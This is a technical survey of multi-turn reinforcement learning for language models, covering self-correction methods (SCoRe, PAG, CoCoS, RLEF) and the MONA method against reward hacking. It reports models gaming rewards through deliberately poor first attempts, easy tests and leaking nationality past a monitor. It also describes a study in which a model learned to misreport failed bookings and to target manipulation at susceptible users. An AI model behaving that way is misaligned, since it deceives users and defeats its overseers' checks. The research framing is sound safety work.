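Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping, and it can easily change which behaviour is best. For example, an agent that earns a reward for each step towards a goal, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can collect more by walking in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and adds

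$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The best policies stay the same. No other bonus based on transitions can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

In the proof, the intermediate potentials cancel over an episode of $T$ steps, so the additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. The policy doesn't influence the starting state, but in a short episode it does influence the final one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every final state.

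SCoRe's bonus looks like potential-based shaping with $\Phi$ equal to $\alpha$ times the correctness of the latest attempt. True potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$ would add $\alpha r_1$ after the first attempt and subtract it after the second, whatever the second attempt's result. These terms would cancel, so two correct attempts would still receive a total reward of 2, and correcting a mistake would receive 1. SCoRe omits the $\alpha r_1$ added after the first attempt and keeps $\alpha r_2$ at the end, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Instead, SCoRe guards against deliberate failure through the way it divides credit between the attempts.

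The theorem's guarantee would also be of limited use here, because Kumar and colleagues wanted to favour correction over a strategy that could score just as well on the training problems. Potential-based shaping would leave the two strategies tied, although it might affect which one the model learned first.

### Repairing more mistakes or spoiling fewer answers

The mathematics experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 MATH problems. The code experiments trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the MBPP set of Python problems and tested it on another set, HumanEval. Self-Refine is a prompting method in which the model criticises its own answer before revising it. The table again gives percentages of all problems.

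| Test and method | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7 | 52.5 | −1.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

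On MATH, the model mostly learned when to leave an answer alone. Accuracy on the second attempt rose by 23 points, of which 7.4 came from better first attempts and 15.6 from the change between attempts. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (7 problems, down from 79) and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers (29 problems, up from 23). The model also got somewhat better at correcting mistakes, since it made those 29 corrections with fewer wrong first attempts to work on. It corrected 14.5% of them, up from just under 10%.

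Part of the untrained model's poor score probably comes from the instruction, which tells it that there might be an error and so encourages it to change its answer. With Self-Refine, the same model changed only 4.2% of answers from correct to incorrect. SCoRe's change in accuracy between attempts was 15.6 points better than the untrained model's with the original instruction, but only 5.4 points better than with Self-Refine.

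The pattern is different on HumanEval. Out of 164 problems, repairs rose from 13 to 25 and spoiled answers fell from 8 to 5, so repairs made up about four fifths of the improvement. This is better evidence that SCoRe can teach a model to find its mistakes, although it rests on a dozen extra repairs.

Revising an answer also requires generating a second solution, and the developer could generate another independent attempt instead. Kumar and colleagues compared the two options on MATH with 32 solutions per problem. Majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points with 32 independent solutions, and by 10.5 points with 16 solutions and a revision of each.

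### Removing one part at a time

| Version of SCoRe, tested on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No first attempts from the current policy | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

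Single-attempt training gave the best first answers, with 61.8% correct, but revising made them worse. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found a related weakness in models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning, which tended to repeat their initial answer when asked to try again. The fairest baseline for SCoRe's practical benefit is the 61.8%, because a developer could train for a single attempt and never ask for a revision. SCoRe beats that baseline by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, while generating two solutions instead of one.

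The change between attempts almost disappeared when the model no longer practised on its own current first attempts, which supports the distribution-shift explanation. Removing either Stage I or the bonus roughly halved the change. These two versions differ too little to rank, since one percentage point is only five problems and the paper gives no results for repeated training runs.

### More attempts and a smaller model

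The main experiments trained the model for only one revision. When asked to revise up to ten times, the MATH model improved slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. The final version of the paper adds a test with three attempts, using the open model Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In this test, Stage I first trained the second attempt, then trained the third while holding the first two in place. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent.

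| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| After training the third attempt | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| After Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Before Stage II, revising raised accuracy by 6.6 points. Afterwards it added only 1 point, because the first attempt had become almost as accurate as the revision, and final accuracy was only 0.8 points higher than before Stage II. Users would benefit from a better answer sooner, but a strong first attempt followed by little improvement is close to the collapse that the bonus was supposed to prevent. *PAG* (2025), which introduces a later method that revises only answers the model judges to be wrong, also reports that SCoRe only partly solves this problem. Gemma kept more of its ability to revise on two other sets of mathematics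 problems, where its third attempt was about 2 points more accurate than its first.

The strongest results come from Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. Google DeepMind released neither the training code nor the fine-tuned models, so other researchers have to rebuild the method from the published equations and settings. A separate revision turn may also add less to models that already check their work as they write. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from errors inserted into their solutions within a single response. SCoRe's model occasionally did something similar. During a second attempt at one problem, it stated that a function had no minimum, then corrected the error and found the right value.

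## Later experiments on learned error correction

SCoRe has the model attempt every problem a second time, including those it has already solved. *PAG*, short for Policy as Generative Verifier, adds a turn between the attempts in which the model checks its own answer. The model writes a new solution only if the check finds an error.

### Checking before revising

During training, an answer checker gives a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 1 for each correct verdict on a solution. After training, the model relies only on its own verdicts.

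Like SCoRe, PAG credits each turn only with its own reward. Suppose revision keeps 90% of correct answers correct and fixes 15% of wrong ones. If the verdict also received credit for the new solution, calling an answer wrong would earn more on average than calling it right, unless the model was at least 92% sure the answer was correct. With separate credit, the threshold is 50%. In an experiment that did pass later rewards back, the model learned to call every answer wrong.

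The PAG paper measured behaviour collapse by tracking how often the second answer differed from the first. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this share dropped quickly in ordinary two-attempt training, dropped less with SCoRe and stayed higher with PAG. A version of PAG that revised every answer, whatever the verdict, also collapsed. The verdict probably helps because the model then revises only answers it judges wrong, and repeating one of those rarely gives a right answer. About 18% of them are right, compared with about 62% of all the trained model's first answers.

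The table shows accuracy in per cent, before and after revision. The last column averages four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | Llama-3-8B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| One attempt | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two attempts, no check | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
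| SCoRe (rebuilt) | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG's final accuracy is 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than SCoRe's. For the two larger models, this lead comes from better first attempts, since SCoRe gains more than PAG from revising. Ordinary two-attempt training finishes within half a point of SCoRe in every column, even though it made the smallest model almost stop changing its answers, so this collapse lowered accuracy only slightly on these tests.

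The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model was better at finding its mistakes than fixing them. It recognised 66% of its wrong answers, equal to a quarter of all problems, but revision raised its accuracy by only 3 points. Its verdicts on whether its answers were correct were accurate 82% of the time, up from 30% before training. Random guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model must often have given no usable verdict, and part of the improvement probably came from learning to give one.

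### Combining the rewards of both attempts

*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* explains why SCoRe's strict penalty on the first attempt failed with small models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two programs are this similar, an update that changes the second also changes the first, which the penalty counteracts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to write second programs that differed from the first, the same penalty no longer caused a collapse.

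Their own method, CoCoS, drops this penalty and gives both attempts credit for a combined reward:

$$R = \gamma r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - (1-\gamma)\,r_1.$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the fractions of unit tests that the first and second programs pass, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward is 1 if the first program fails every test and the second passes them all, and 0.5 if both pass every test.

This formula can give a model more reward for getting its first attempt wrong. Typical mistakes lower the reward, because the trained model repairs only 20% of its wrong programs and keeps 96% of its right ones correct. If each program is simply right or wrong, the average reward is 0.20 after a wrong first attempt and 0.46 after a right one. But some mistakes are easy to repair, as in one of the paper's examples, where the model fixes a program by renaming a function whose code was already correct. A model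 that misnamed functions on purpose and then corrected the names could get a reward close to 1.

First attempts got worse with $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 1$, which counts only the second attempt, the model didn't learn to correct itself. With $\gamma = 0.5$, first attempts on the MBPP programming problems were 45.0% correct, close to the 46.4% from training only the second attempt, so there is no sign that the model failed first attempts on purpose.

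Revision then raised Qwen's accuracy to 54.2%, repairing 11.0% of programs and breaking 1.8%. When only the second attempt was trained, accuracy was 48.6%. CoCoS therefore avoided collapse with Qwen, but the gain from revision varied between models, from 12.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B to only 2.2 for Llama-3.2-1B. (The larger gain is attributed to Llama in the paper's text but to DeepSeek-Coder in its tables.) Basing the reward on the share of tests passed also helped, as Qwen's second attempts reached only 51.2% with an all-or-nothing reward.

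### Many revisions of one first attempt

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a picture of a chart. After its first attempt, the model receives the chart its code produced, or the error message if the code crashed. This feedback comes from outside the model, so the self-correction isn't intrinsic, but the model still has to identify the chart's errors itself.

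The experiments compared two ways of sampling attempts for GRPO. In full-trajectory training, each of the eight samples in a group has its own first attempt and revision. In shared-first-turn training, the model writes one first attempt and eight revisions of it, and is trained only on the revisions. All eight start from the same code, so a revision gets no credit for following a good first attempt.

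The scores in the table measure how well the text, colours, layout and chart type match the original, out of 100.

| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Charts made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory, final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, with bonus and half credit for the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 55.6% |
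| Shared first turn | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared first turn, then full trajectory | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

When any improvement earned a bonus of just 0.1, the model learned to write very poor first attempts that it could then improve. SCoRe applies its bonus only to the second attempt, but this experiment applied it to the whole trajectory, including the first attempt. Adding the first attempt's score to the reward stopped this behavior, but the model then repeated its code more than half the time.

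Tang and colleagues explain the repetition much as one can explain it for SCoRe. Before this training, rewriting code that already ran made the chart worse on average, so the model did better by copying it. Sharing the first turn reduces collapse without a bonus, and a second stage of full-trajectory training then raises both scores. Most of the 2.3-point gain between the two attempts in the last row comes from code that had crashed. Charts that already rendered improved by an average of 0.55 points, which accounts for only about 0.5 points of that gain.

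The final model, which also learned from another model's ratings of its charts, scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 after one revision. A version trained for a single attempt scored 84.3. With four attempts the multi-turn model reached 86.5, so a developer has to run several turns to get a clear benefit.

### When test results report the error

Test results show whether a program failed and often how. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 to use these results on competitive programming problems. The model gets up to three attempts at each problem. If a program fails the public tests, the results are added to the conversation and the model tries again. The final reward depends on private tests, so the model can't succeed by copying expected outputs from the feedback. Training uses PPO with one value estimate per turn.

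The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model can write three programs and submit one.

| Model | Independent attempts | Successive attempts with test results |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

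Before training, the models gained almost nothing from the feedback and often resubmitted the same program. Training them to imitate successful conversations didn't help on these problems either. After reinforcement learning on single attempts, the larger model solved 32.9% of the problems when given feedback, so much of its rise to 40.1% depended on training with feedback from the tests.

Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the feedback by replacing it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. Given ten conversations per problem, they still solved nearly as many problems at least once as with the real feedback, because they kept trying varied programs. The training had therefore taught them both to use feedback and to vary their attempts.

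In this set-up, the model gains little by copying its previous program, because a new turn follows only a failed public test and the same program would fail again. The conversation also ends once a program passes the public tests, which prevents the model from changing most correct programs into incorrect ones. Intrinsic self-correction has neither advantage, and most of SCoRe's improvement on mathematics came from learning not to change correct answers into incorrect ones.

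*MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO to the same kind of feedback. It samples eight programs and then eight revisions of each one that fails. Instead of giving every attempt in a trajectory the final reward, MURPHY calculates a separate reward for each failed program from what its revisions achieved, using one of two rules:

$$\tilde r(v) = \max\Bigl(r(v),\, \max_{u} \tilde r(u)\Bigr) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(r(v) + \gamma\, \text{mean}_{u}\, \tilde r(u)\Bigr),$$

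where $v$ is the failed program, $u$ runs over its revisions and $r$ is the share of tests passed. Suppose a program passes 20% of the tests, one revision passes them all, and the other seven stay at 20%. The maximum rule gives the program a reward of 1, and the mean rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives it 0.25.

The maximum rule worked better than the mean. On HumanEval, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reached 52.2% after three attempts with the maximum and 41.9% with the mean. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was only one point. But the maximum can give too much credit to useless first attempts. If each revision has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 57% of the time. MURPHY beat the strongest competing method by up to 6.2 points after three attempts and did about as well as its competitors on the first.

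Under the maximum rule, a model earns no more for solving a problem on the first attempt than for failing and then succeeding on one revision. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, warns that rewarding only the final or best turn encourages weak first attempts. Each extra turn takes time for compiling and testing, so the paper's reward puts most of the weight on the first turn.

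### Revision inside one long answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often recheck it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this rechecking achieves. They took 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to locate every candidate answer in each solution. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

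Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, about as much as PAG gains from a separate revision.

These numbers understate how often the models correct themselves, because this method doesn't count corrections made before a model reaches any answer, such as fixing an algebra mistake. Many first answers were also right, so confirming them was correct.

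Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from reflection. They made six training sets by cutting solutions off after the first through sixth candidate answers, then trained two smaller models on equal numbers of tokens from each set. Training on solutions with six candidate answers gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and better corrections for only 0.3. In SCoRe's Gemma experiment, most of the benefit also moved to the first attempt.

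Models that haven't learned to recheck their work may still be able to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models the same error either as someone else's text or as their own output, and they often corrected it only in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of this failure at 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Several reasoning models most often begin with a similar word when they continue from their own error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* inserted errors into solutions and found that every model lost a meaningful amount of accuracy except the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

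Adding a turn that only prompts a model to check its work helps less if the model already does so. PAG and CoCoS didn't start from reasoning models, so their gains may not carry over to such models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives reasoning models an extra revision turn after their own deliberation, but it cautions that this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Further turns are much easier to justify when they bring new information, such as test results or tool output, that a model can't get by rereading its work.

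### Success with more attempts or more turns

Agents that use tools get such information at every turn. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, asked whether training makes their individual steps better or makes them better at recovering from bad ones. They used a measure introduced earlier in 2026:

$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = \Pr\bigl[\text{at least one of } K \text{ independent trajectories succeeds within } T \text{ turns}\bigr].$$

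In Pass@($K$,$T$), $K$ is the number of separate attempts and $T$ is the number of turns allowed in each. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time within ten turns and 5% within three, Pass@(8,10) is 83% and Pass@(8,3) is 34%.

The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every prompt included the number of turns remaining. The table shows Pass@8, in per cent, for the 4-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the turns and with all of them.

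| Task | Full limit | Base, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Base, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 70 turns | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| Programming with test results (DeepCoder-MT) | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Database queries (InterCode-SQL) | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training helps on every task when the model has all its turns, but with a quarter of them it either stops helping or lowers scores. The larger model shows the same pattern, and under the short limit training lowers its programming score from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some Frozen Lake and tool tasks are impossible in so few turns, but the programming and database tasks can all in principle be solved in one, so impossible tasks can't explain the result there.

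### Better recovery without better steps

To compare single steps, Zhu and colleagues put the base and trained versions of the 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations, half from each model's trajectories. Each model proposed 16 next actions, and they compared the average scores. In Frozen Lake, they scored each move by its exact Q-value, assuming the best possible moves afterward. In programming, the score was the share of tests that the new program passed.

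They then repeated the comparison after injecting an error. In Frozen Lake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In programming, a smaller model altered the code so that it passed fewer tests.

| | Programming | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's step better, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model's step better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
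| Success from an error, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success from an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model's steps were no better on average and slightly worse in places, mainly early in a trajectory, but it did better in later turns. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

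An outcome reward allows this pattern because solving a task on the tenth turn gets the same reward as solving it on the first. Under such a reward, a weak first step can even be sensible, since a quick program that fails may reveal what the tests require. The programming score doesn't count that information, so a useful experiment can score as a bad step. The Frozen Lake score avoids this problem because a Q-value includes expected later rewards, but the task is a small puzzle with known rules.

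The injected errors are also artificial, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. Another model wrote the programming errors, and *Self-Correction Bench* found that models correct others' mistakes more readily than their own. A test with real errors therefore provides useful support: starting from 191 tool-call trajectories that contained a mistake, the trained model corrected it in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

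In *RLEF*, multi-turn training lowered the smaller model's score on independent attempts but raised the larger model's. Better credit assignment can also change the result. When Zhu and colleagues trained with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, steps in Frozen Lake improved in ordinary situations as well as after errors. Steps did not improve in this way in programming, where states rarely repeat. Results on these two tasks show that success can rise without better steps when every turn gets the same credit, but two tasks are too few to show that multi-turn training usually has this effect.

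### How likely the base model was to do the same

The trained agents succeeded on tasks that the base model kept failing even with many attempts. To test whether they did so by taking steps the base model was unlikely to take, the researchers measured how probable each agent's actions were under the base model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The average negative log-likelihood (higher means less probable) was 12.20 for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the base model could plausibly have taken most of the same steps.

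They then compared whole trajectories using the log-likelihood ratio

$$\text{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_t \Bigl[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(r_t \mid h_t)\Bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the complete response at turn $t$, including the reasoning, and $h_t$ is the history. The ratio reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 for the base model's. A large gap remained between trajectories of similar length. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the model more reliable at putting plausible steps together into a long solution.

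That is possible, but small differences can produce a large ratio. Over 50 turns of 300 tokens, making each token 1.5% more likely is enough to reach 228. The first measurement also counts only actions, while the second includes the reasoning, so part of the gap may come from how the trained model words its reasoning.

### Training with different turn limits

BudgetMix changes only the number of turns allowed during training. For each task, it picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number, in steps of 10%, states the limit in the prompt, and gives no reward to an agent that runs out of turns. All attempts in a GRPO group share the same limit, so no attempt is rated lower merely because it had fewer turns.

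Zhu and colleagues combined BudgetMix with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO on all four tasks and both model sizes. The table shows the average gain in Pass@8 over ordinary training with the full limit.

| Turns allowed in the test | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points |
| 75% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 1.3 points |

With all turns available, BudgetMix scored higher in 22 of 24 comparisons and lost by at most 0.3 points in the other two. For the smaller model trained with GRPO on programming, success with a quarter of the turns rose from 29.2% to 38.1%, above the base model's 34.0%. The quality of single steps stayed level or rose slightly during training.

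Scoring each step directly is an alternative that requires accurate scores. In Frozen Lake, using exact Q-values as the scores made success more stable across turn limits. But even GPT-5.6-Sol didn't give consistently useful scores across tasks when used to judge individual steps.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The ability to correct mistakes is less useful when an agent can't undo its actions. Suppose an untrained agent makes mistakes in 1% of its actions and repairs 30% of them, while a trained agent makes mistakes in 2% of its actions and repairs 80% of them. Over 20 actions, the chance of at least one unrepaired mistake is about 13% for the untrained agent and 8% for the trained one. If the mistakes are bank transfers to the wrong account, which neither agent can reverse, the chance rises to about 18% for the untrained agent and 33% for the trained one.

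Zhu and colleagues raise this risk for financial and database operations. Their experiments don't measure it, because an agent that makes a mistake and later repairs it gets the same reward as one that never made it. A developer who needs careful first actions would have to measure their quality separately, or penalize mistakes in the reward even when the agent repairs them.

BudgetMix only partly solves the problem. A tight turn limit penalises wasted turns, which makes early decisions matter more, but it also gives an agent with two turns left a reason to skip useful steps, such as looking up an account number before a transfer.

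## When optimising over many turns rewards harmful strategies

Multi-turn training credits an early action for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to ask which game a user means by "football" before answering. But if the reward has a flaw, the training also reinforces early actions that make the flaw easier to exploit later. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want.

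Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking "multi-step" if it takes at least two actions and none of them would earn the high return alone. Such strategies are hard to spot because each action can look harmless, and because an early action can weaken the checks on later ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how promising the action looks.

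### Replacing future rewards with a judgement

In state $s$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ with the highest Q-value:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr].$$

MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's approval, $r^A$, and maximises

$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, but must give the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Developers implement this by cutting each trajectory into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the reward and running a standard policy gradient. SCoRe also stops later rewards from reaching the first attempt, which keeps its progress bonus from rewarding deliberate mistakes.

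MONA can still teach a model to ask about football. If the overseer expects the user's response to raise the chance of success to 90%, the approval for asking is 0.9. Answering at once ends the task, so its approval is 0. Asking then scores $-0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8$ and answering scores 0.5, the same as their Q-values.

The two objectives differ when an action helps for a reason the overseer wouldn't endorse. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of 0.1 if the tests are valid, then a reward equal to the fraction of those tests the program passes. The model's programs pass 90% of easy tests but 60% of thorough ones.

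| Tests | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests over thorough ones. With MONA, if the overseer checks only whether the tests are valid, both kinds earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model towards easy ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the exploit. If the overseer also rated how much the tests covered, training would favour thorough ones.

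Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Because the proof covers incentives and not behaviour, a model might also bring a harmful strategy from earlier training, or take the first step of an exploit because that step looks good for another reason.

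### Three tasks with a built-in exploit

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks designed to contain a multi-step exploit:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write thorough tests, then a program that solves the problem | Write tests that poor programs pass | Higher measured reward, worse programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
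| Loan decisions | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Convey the nationality indirectly | Scores above the limit for decisions that ignore nationality | Scores close to that limit |
| Grid puzzle | Push one box into a hole | Block a camera and collect the reward twice | Exploit in 91.5% of episodes | Exploit in 0% |

The first two tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both training methods gave the same reward for each step, but only ordinary training passed the second reward back to the first step. In the programming task, a language model scored the tests for validity but not for coverage, as in the example above. Ordinary training produced programs that received higher measured reward but did worse on separate tests that the agent never saw.

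The loan task used synthetic data in which the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The agent given ordinary training exceeded this limit, yet the monitor that checked the summaries for nationality almost never flagged any. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

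The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide the information. In one experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that mentioning nationality earned more, and the model still conveyed it only indirectly.

The figures for the grid puzzle come from a version trained with PPO, in which MONA produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In another test, an agent that always used the exploit at the start stopped using it after training with MONA. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover the exploit.

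All three tasks are artificial. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to write bad code because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve much. The experiments show that MONA can prevent this kind of exploit, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces one in practice. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that exploits may become more pronounced over longer interactions, but leaves multi-turn experiments to future work.

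### What MONA gives up

If the overseer doesn't see a strategy's value, MONA can reinforce it only by accident. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. This limitation isn't worth accepting in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a surprising strategy could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

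The size of the loss depends on the overseer. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval equals the true value of each step under that policy. If the approval instead equals the value of each step under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. The second result follows from the policy improvement theorem, which also underlies IterPO.

The IterPO experiments give a rough idea of how much short-sighted training reduces the gain in performance when no overseer makes up for it. Averaged over the six negotiation games that Jiang and colleagues used, IterPO raised the score by 0.15, and the version that ignored later turns raised it by 0.09, about three fifths as much. Good approval from an overseer might recover some of the difference, but nobody has tested MONA on these games.

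MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises the tests. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA with more capable systems in mind, and for the systems of early 2025 they recommended better monitoring instead.

### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train on reactions from users, such as a thumbs up or down, which cost much less to collect than ratings from paid reviewers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this by repeatedly training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with KTO on thumbs up and down from simulated users. Some of these users were tempted by harmful habits, some were trying to make a booking with a faulty tool, some were undecided about a risky action, and some had strong political opinions.

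The researchers designed the feedback so that users sometimes rewarded bad behaviour. For example, users couldn't see that a booking had failed, so they approved when the model said it had succeeded. The model had safety training and at first behaved acceptably in most of these situations, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful choices, misreport failed bookings and agree with extreme political views.

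In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, so that only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sound advice to everyone else. It used background information in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, even when that information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

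A simple calculation shows why such behaviour is hard to detect. Suppose sound advice earns a thumbs up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall approval rates are:

| Strategy | Approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
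| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

Treating the groups differently gives the highest reward, but approval rises by only 1.4 points and 98% of conversations look the same as before.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training and using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The safety data did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Filtering often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the model trained on filtered data stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

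Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't stop the behaviour either. The model almost always justified harmful replies by saying they were good for the user.

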